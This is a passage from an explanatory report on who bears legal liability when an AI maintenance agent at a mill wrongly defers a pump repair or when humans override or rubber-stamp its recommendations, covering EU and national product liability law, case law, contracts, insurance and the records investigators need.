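- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, such as a duty to keep logs.
- The product caused the harm through an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if either is likely but excessively difficult to prove, for example because the technology is complex. The technician doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumption about missing logs will help most with high-risk AI, because the AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs. The monitor on the mill's pump is probably not high-risk, so missing logs may not count against its supplier in the same way.

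### The start date and the state of national law

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Germany's law also covers products released on 9 December itself. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so the two regimes will coexist for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). But a substantial update could bring old software under the new rules, because the new directive treats a substantially modified product as new.

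Many countries were late in passing the national laws implementing the Directive. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) found that, about two months before the deadline, only Hungary and Croatia had finished, another 12 countries had started, and 13 had reported no significant progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by the same date, although the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline.

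If a country misses the deadline, an injured worker there generally can't sue a private supplier under the Directive alone. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the worker may have a claim against the state.

The Directive doesn't replace national negligence law. The European Commission had hoped to adapt that law to AI through a separate proposal but withdrew it in 2025, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back. Italy has already gone further on its own, with a decree in force since 30 September 2026 that gives people harmed by AI a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liability insurer (Mondaq, *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*).

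### A deferred repair that injures a worker

Suppose the agent postpones a repair on a hot-water pump by a month. The seal bursts in the third week, and the water scalds one of the mill's technicians.

| Party | Legal ground | Proof needed | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | Britain: negligence. US: workers' compensation | Britain: a careful employer would have done the repair on time, and this would have prevented the injury. US: the injury arose from work | Britain: the forecast justified waiting. US: usually none |
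| Software supplier | Product liability or negligence | A defect or carelessness that caused the injury | The mill used the software outside the tested conditions |
| Integrator | Negligence, or product liability if it substantially modified the software | It linked the wrong sensor or gave the agent too much access | The fault was in a part it didn't change |
| Pump maker | Product liability | The pump or its maintenance instructions were unsafe | The seal wore normally, and the mill ignored the service interval |
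| Planner | Negligence, with the employer normally paying | A competent planner would have stopped the deferral | The planner had no evidence or no power to refuse |

Negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care. American courts sometimes use a formula from *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), which requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Postponing a job by a month might save the mill 500 dollars. If the seal has a 2% chance of failing in that month, and a failure has a 1 in 200 chance of killing someone, the expected harm is 1,000 dollars at 10 million dollars a death, so the deferral is negligent under the formula.

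A company that does this calculation and postpones the repair anyway creates evidence against itself. In *Grimshaw v Ford* (1981), a California court upheld punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, partly because Ford had weighed the cost of safety improvements against deaths and injuries. This is a reason to set a fixed limit on the risk of injury, but not to avoid calculating it.

To prove causation, the technician only has to show that a new seal would probably have lasted through the third week, not that the failure was likely when the agent postponed the repair. A 2% forecast may help the mill argue that it took reasonable care, but it doesn't help it dispute causation.

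In Britain, the technician can sue the mill, which must by law have at least £5 million of employers' liability insurance. In *Wilsons and Clyde Coal v English* (1937), the House of Lords held that an employer can't escape its duty to provide safe equipment and a safe system of work by giving the job to someone else. Under the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969, an employer is also liable for an equipment defect that is a third party's fault. The Act's wording could cover a worn seal that a supplier's software failed to detect, but no court appears to have decided whether it does.

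*Stark v Post Office*, which held an employer strictly liable when a postman's brake failed, is now less useful to injured workers. Since October 2013, a breach of the work equipment regulations has generally not been enough for a civil claim, so the worker has to prove negligence, although the regulator can still prosecute the breach.

In the United States, workers' compensation pays an injured technician's medical bills and part of the lost wages, often two-thirds, without proof of fault. In return, the technician usually can't sue the mill. The technician can still sue the software supplier, the integrator or the pump maker for full damages, so the technician's lawyer has a strong reason to look for a fault in the software even if the mill's decisions did more harm.

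American product liability is mostly state law, and courts differ on whether software is a product. Britain has strict product liability under its Consumer Protection Act 1987, but software supplied online fits the act poorly. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed including software and AI in the product liability rules. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the law has not changed yet. Northern Ireland must adopt the EU rules, although Eversheds Sutherland reports no significant progress there as of September.

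A contract can specify who reimburses whom, but it can't transfer the employer's safety duty to the supplier. Under the EU's 1989 directive on safety at work, employers remain responsible even when they hire outside specialists, and even though workers have safety duties of their own. American and British law treat the employer's basic duty the same way.

Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed in 2000, killing 88 people. The airline had extended the interval for lubricating a screw that moves part of the tail, and the US regulator had approved the change. The NTSB listed both the longer interval and the approval as contributing causes. Nearly all the families' claims were settled, so they set little precedent.

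The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005 led to judgments against several companies. A tank overflowed because its gauge had stuck and its independent shut-off switch didn't work. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the supplier had not made this clear to the company that installed and maintained it. In the civil case, the High Court held the oil company Total responsible for a supervisor's negligence. In 2010, a criminal court fined Total 3.6 million pounds. It also convicted the switch's supplier and the maintenance contractor and fined them 1,000 pounds each.

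### An operator who overrides a correct shutdown

Now the AI correctly requests a stop, but the operator cancels it. The pump fails an hour later and injures a colleague.

| Party | Legal ground | Proof needed | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | Responsibility for its employee's negligence, or workers' compensation in the US | The operator was careless while doing the job | The operator broke a clear rule, which is rarely enough |
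| Software supplier | Product liability | Frequent false requests or a confusing screen made a wrong override likely | The request was correct |
| Integrator | Negligence | It let one person cancel a stop with no time limit | The mill asked for that design |
| Pump maker | Product liability | The pump lacked a necessary guard | The pump met the safety rules, and people chose to keep it running |
| Operator | Negligence, or a criminal breach of a worker's safety duty in Britain | A competent operator would have let the pump stop | Nine in ten earlier requests were false, or a manager gave the order |

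The supplier is in its strongest position when an operator cancels a correct request from its system. The operator then seems most to blame, but the case against them depends heavily on what the company had taught its staff to expect. An operator who has correctly cancelled nine false requests has some reason to doubt the tenth. A log showing that the vibration had doubled in the previous hour would weaken that defence.

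An American company may lose some of its protection from injured workers' lawsuits if its managers made overrides routine. In *Laidlow v Hariton Machinery* (2002), the employer had kept the safety guard on a rolling mill tied back for years, except when inspectors came. Workers' compensation law usually bars employees from suing their employer over injuries, but the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed the injured worker to sue because a jury could find that the employer had known injury was virtually certain. Most careless overrides wouldn't meet that standard.

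### An engineer who approves a wrong recommendation

Suppose a maintenance engineer has four minutes to review each recommendation and wrongly approves one to defer maintenance on a pump. The pump then injures a visiting contractor's technician.

The technician can usually sue the mill for negligence, even in the United States, because the workers' compensation rule mainly protects the technician's own employer. Some states extend that protection to companies that hire contractors. The technician has to show that a careful company would not have approved the deferral. The mill's obvious defence is that a qualified engineer reviewed the deferral, but a schedule that allows four minutes for a review that takes 15 is evidence of an unsafe system of work.

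The supplier will point to the approval too. Under the Directive, a third party's mistake doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person if the product was also defective. The supplier may still be able to recover part of the payment from the mill under national law. American juries often divide the fault directly. In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned 33% of the fault for a fatal crash to Tesla and 67% to the driver, who had been using Autopilot and had looked away to find a dropped phone. Tesla said it would appeal.

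The technician could claim against the integrator if its screen hid the original due date or the raw signal. The integrator would probably reply that the mill approved the screen design. The pump's maker is liable only if the pump or its instructions were unsafe, and it will argue that following the service interval would have prevented the failure.

The engineer has a personal duty to take care, and the technician would have to show that a competent engineer with the same information would have refused. Lack of time is a reasonable defence if the engineer reported the problem, but a weaker one if they told managers the reviews were thorough. In practice, the employer or its insurer nearly always pays. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords allowed an employer to recover damages from a careless employee, but British insurers later agreed not to use that right except in cases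 such as wilful misconduct.

Criminal law is a greater personal risk. Under the Italian decree that Mondaq describes, omitting mandatory safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI is a crime if the omission endangers life. This seems aimed at whoever fails to provide the oversight rather than at an engineer who makes one bad decision, but no court appears to have tested it.

### What the contracts decide

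Software contracts often restrict how the customer may use the product. Sun's Java licence stated that the software was not intended for the "design, construction, operation or maintenance of any nuclear facility". An advisory-only clause similarly limits the supplier's exposure by making the customer responsible for every decision. The clause becomes less convincing once the supplier sells a function that releases work orders without approval. This approach also appears outside industrial software. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan has left the losses caused by its AI agent with the client.

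A liability cap usually matters more. Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement limits liability to what the customer paid for the service "during the 12 months before the liability arose". If the mill pays 30,000 dollars a year for monitoring on similar terms, and a missed fault costs it an extra 380,000, it can recover at most 8% of the loss.

Courts don't always enforce caps on liability. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a computer company's software overstated the number of people who would pay a local tax, so the council set the tax too low. The English courts rejected ICL's cap of 100,000 pounds as unreasonable, partly because the company had 50 million pounds of insurance. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap between two experienced businesses that had negotiated their contract. In Britain, no clause can exclude liability for death or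 injury caused by negligence, and the Directive bars any contractual limit on an injured person's claim against a manufacturer.

Suppliers have a legitimate reason to refuse unlimited liability. If 40 of 1,000 monitored machines fail each year and the software misses four of them, those misses add $1.52 million in costs. A supplier that promised to cover this would have to raise its annual price by about $1,520 per machine. A performance guarantee can be cheaper if it covers only a tested missed-fault rate and excludes machines with broken sensors.

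Some service contracts make the supplier bear the cost of downtime. Under Rolls-Royce's "Power by the Hour", airlines pay for engine flying hours, so the manufacturer earns less when an engine is out of service. This gives the supplier a reason to prevent failures, but it can also encourage the supplier to delay maintenance. Suppose a pump supplier pays the mill 5,000 dollars for each hour of downtime, but nothing for work done in the planned window. Stopping now takes eight hours and costs the supplier 40,000 dollars, while a failure takes 48 hours and costs 240,000. The supplier will wait until the chance of failure exceeds 16.7%, although the mill's threshold is 10.5%. The contract should therefore let the mill order a stop, and should not penalise the supplier for stopping the pump as a precaution.

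CISA advises operating companies to put incident response and audit rights into cloud contracts. Without audit rights, the mill may have to sue its supplier to learn why the agent postponed a job.

### Insurance

Insurance for lost production usually covers only losses caused by physical damage, so it may pay after a bearing failure but not after an unnecessary shutdown. Injury claims come under employers' or general liability policies, and a software supplier may also have professional liability cover for bad advice.

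Insurers have started to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and management policies, which applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. Under Verisk's wording, an insurer might pay for a mistake by a conventional forecasting model but refuse to pay if a language model wrote the maintenance deferral.

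Existing policies may also be too narrow for the new liability rules. AssCompact's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warns that Germany's new law could leave businesses with gaps in their cover. Some insurers are extending their cover to AI. Munich Re, for example, insures AI suppliers' performance guarantees. Before the mill gives its agent authority to postpone work, it should ask its insurers in writing whether they cover the agent's decisions to postpone. If the agent's mistakes are uninsured, the mill could owe damages it can't pay.

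### Whether nobody is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so its maker and operator may both have too little control to be held responsible. If that is right, no one is responsible for some of the harm these machines cause. In the case of the scalded technician, the supplier never chose to postpone that repair, the planner couldn't see inside the model, and the mill's managers had never heard of the pump.

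Under the Directive, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the resulting harm, even if no one controlled the particular decision. Strict liability of this kind determines who pays, but not whether anyone deserves blame, which is closer to Matthias's concern.

The better reply is that the mill's managers are answerable for the company's decision to give the agent its authority, even if nobody was at fault in the individual deferral. They couldn't predict the particular mistake, but they could know that some deferrals would be wrong. They gained from the savings, and they could test the agent, limit it to certain pumps or keep the approval step. If they handled these precautions well and the pump still failed, it is fairer to call the failure an accident than to look for a culprit, but the company should still compensate the technician.

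In practice, people often blame the person nearest the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the part of a car that collapses to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and the company behind it by shifting blame to a human who had little control. She uses the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447 as examples.

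The death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018, shows how criminal liability can fall on the person supervising an automated system. The car was driving itself, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The National Transportation Safety Board had criticised the driver's inattention and Uber's poor supervision of its drivers.

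The driver failed to do the job, so some blame was fair. But Uber had given one person a monotonous task that people are known to do badly. The mill would do the same by having a planner sign 60 approvals a day. The company should answer first for a bad approval, and the planner should answer personally only for what a competent person could have noticed and stopped.

### Records for an investigator

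These claims can be settled fairly only if an investigator can reconstruct the decision. For the postponed repair, the mill would need at least these records.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data, with times and quality marks | Whether the fault was detectable, and whether a sensor had failed |
| Exact versions of the model, prompt, settings and alarm limits | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
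| Everything the agent retrieved, each tool it called and each reply | Whether it read the right pump's history, and whether the change went through |
| The forecast, its uncertainty and the costs used | Why waiting looked better than repairing |
| The original due date and every later change | How long the job had really been waiting |
| The screen the reviewer saw, with the times of opening and approval | Whether a careful review was possible |
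| The agent's permissions and the mill's register of its authority that day | Whether it was allowed to postpone the job |
| Messages about production targets, staffing and earlier warnings | Whether managers pressed people to keep running |
| Test results, supplier notices and the contract in force | What each company knew and had promised |
| The broken part, photographs and the technician's findings | What actually failed |

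All the systems need synchronised clocks, because a two-minute difference could make an approval appear to come before the warning. After an accident, the mill should copy the records before anyone restarts or updates the software, and keep the broken part somewhere neither the mill's managers nor the supplier can alter it.

Rerunning the agent is a poor substitute for these records. CISA notes that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input doesn't always produce the same output. The supplier may also have withdrawn the version of the model that the agent used by the time a claim reaches court.

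The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is much too short for an injury claim. Under the Directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. The mill should therefore keep records of safety-related deferrals for at least ten years, and require its supplier to do the same.
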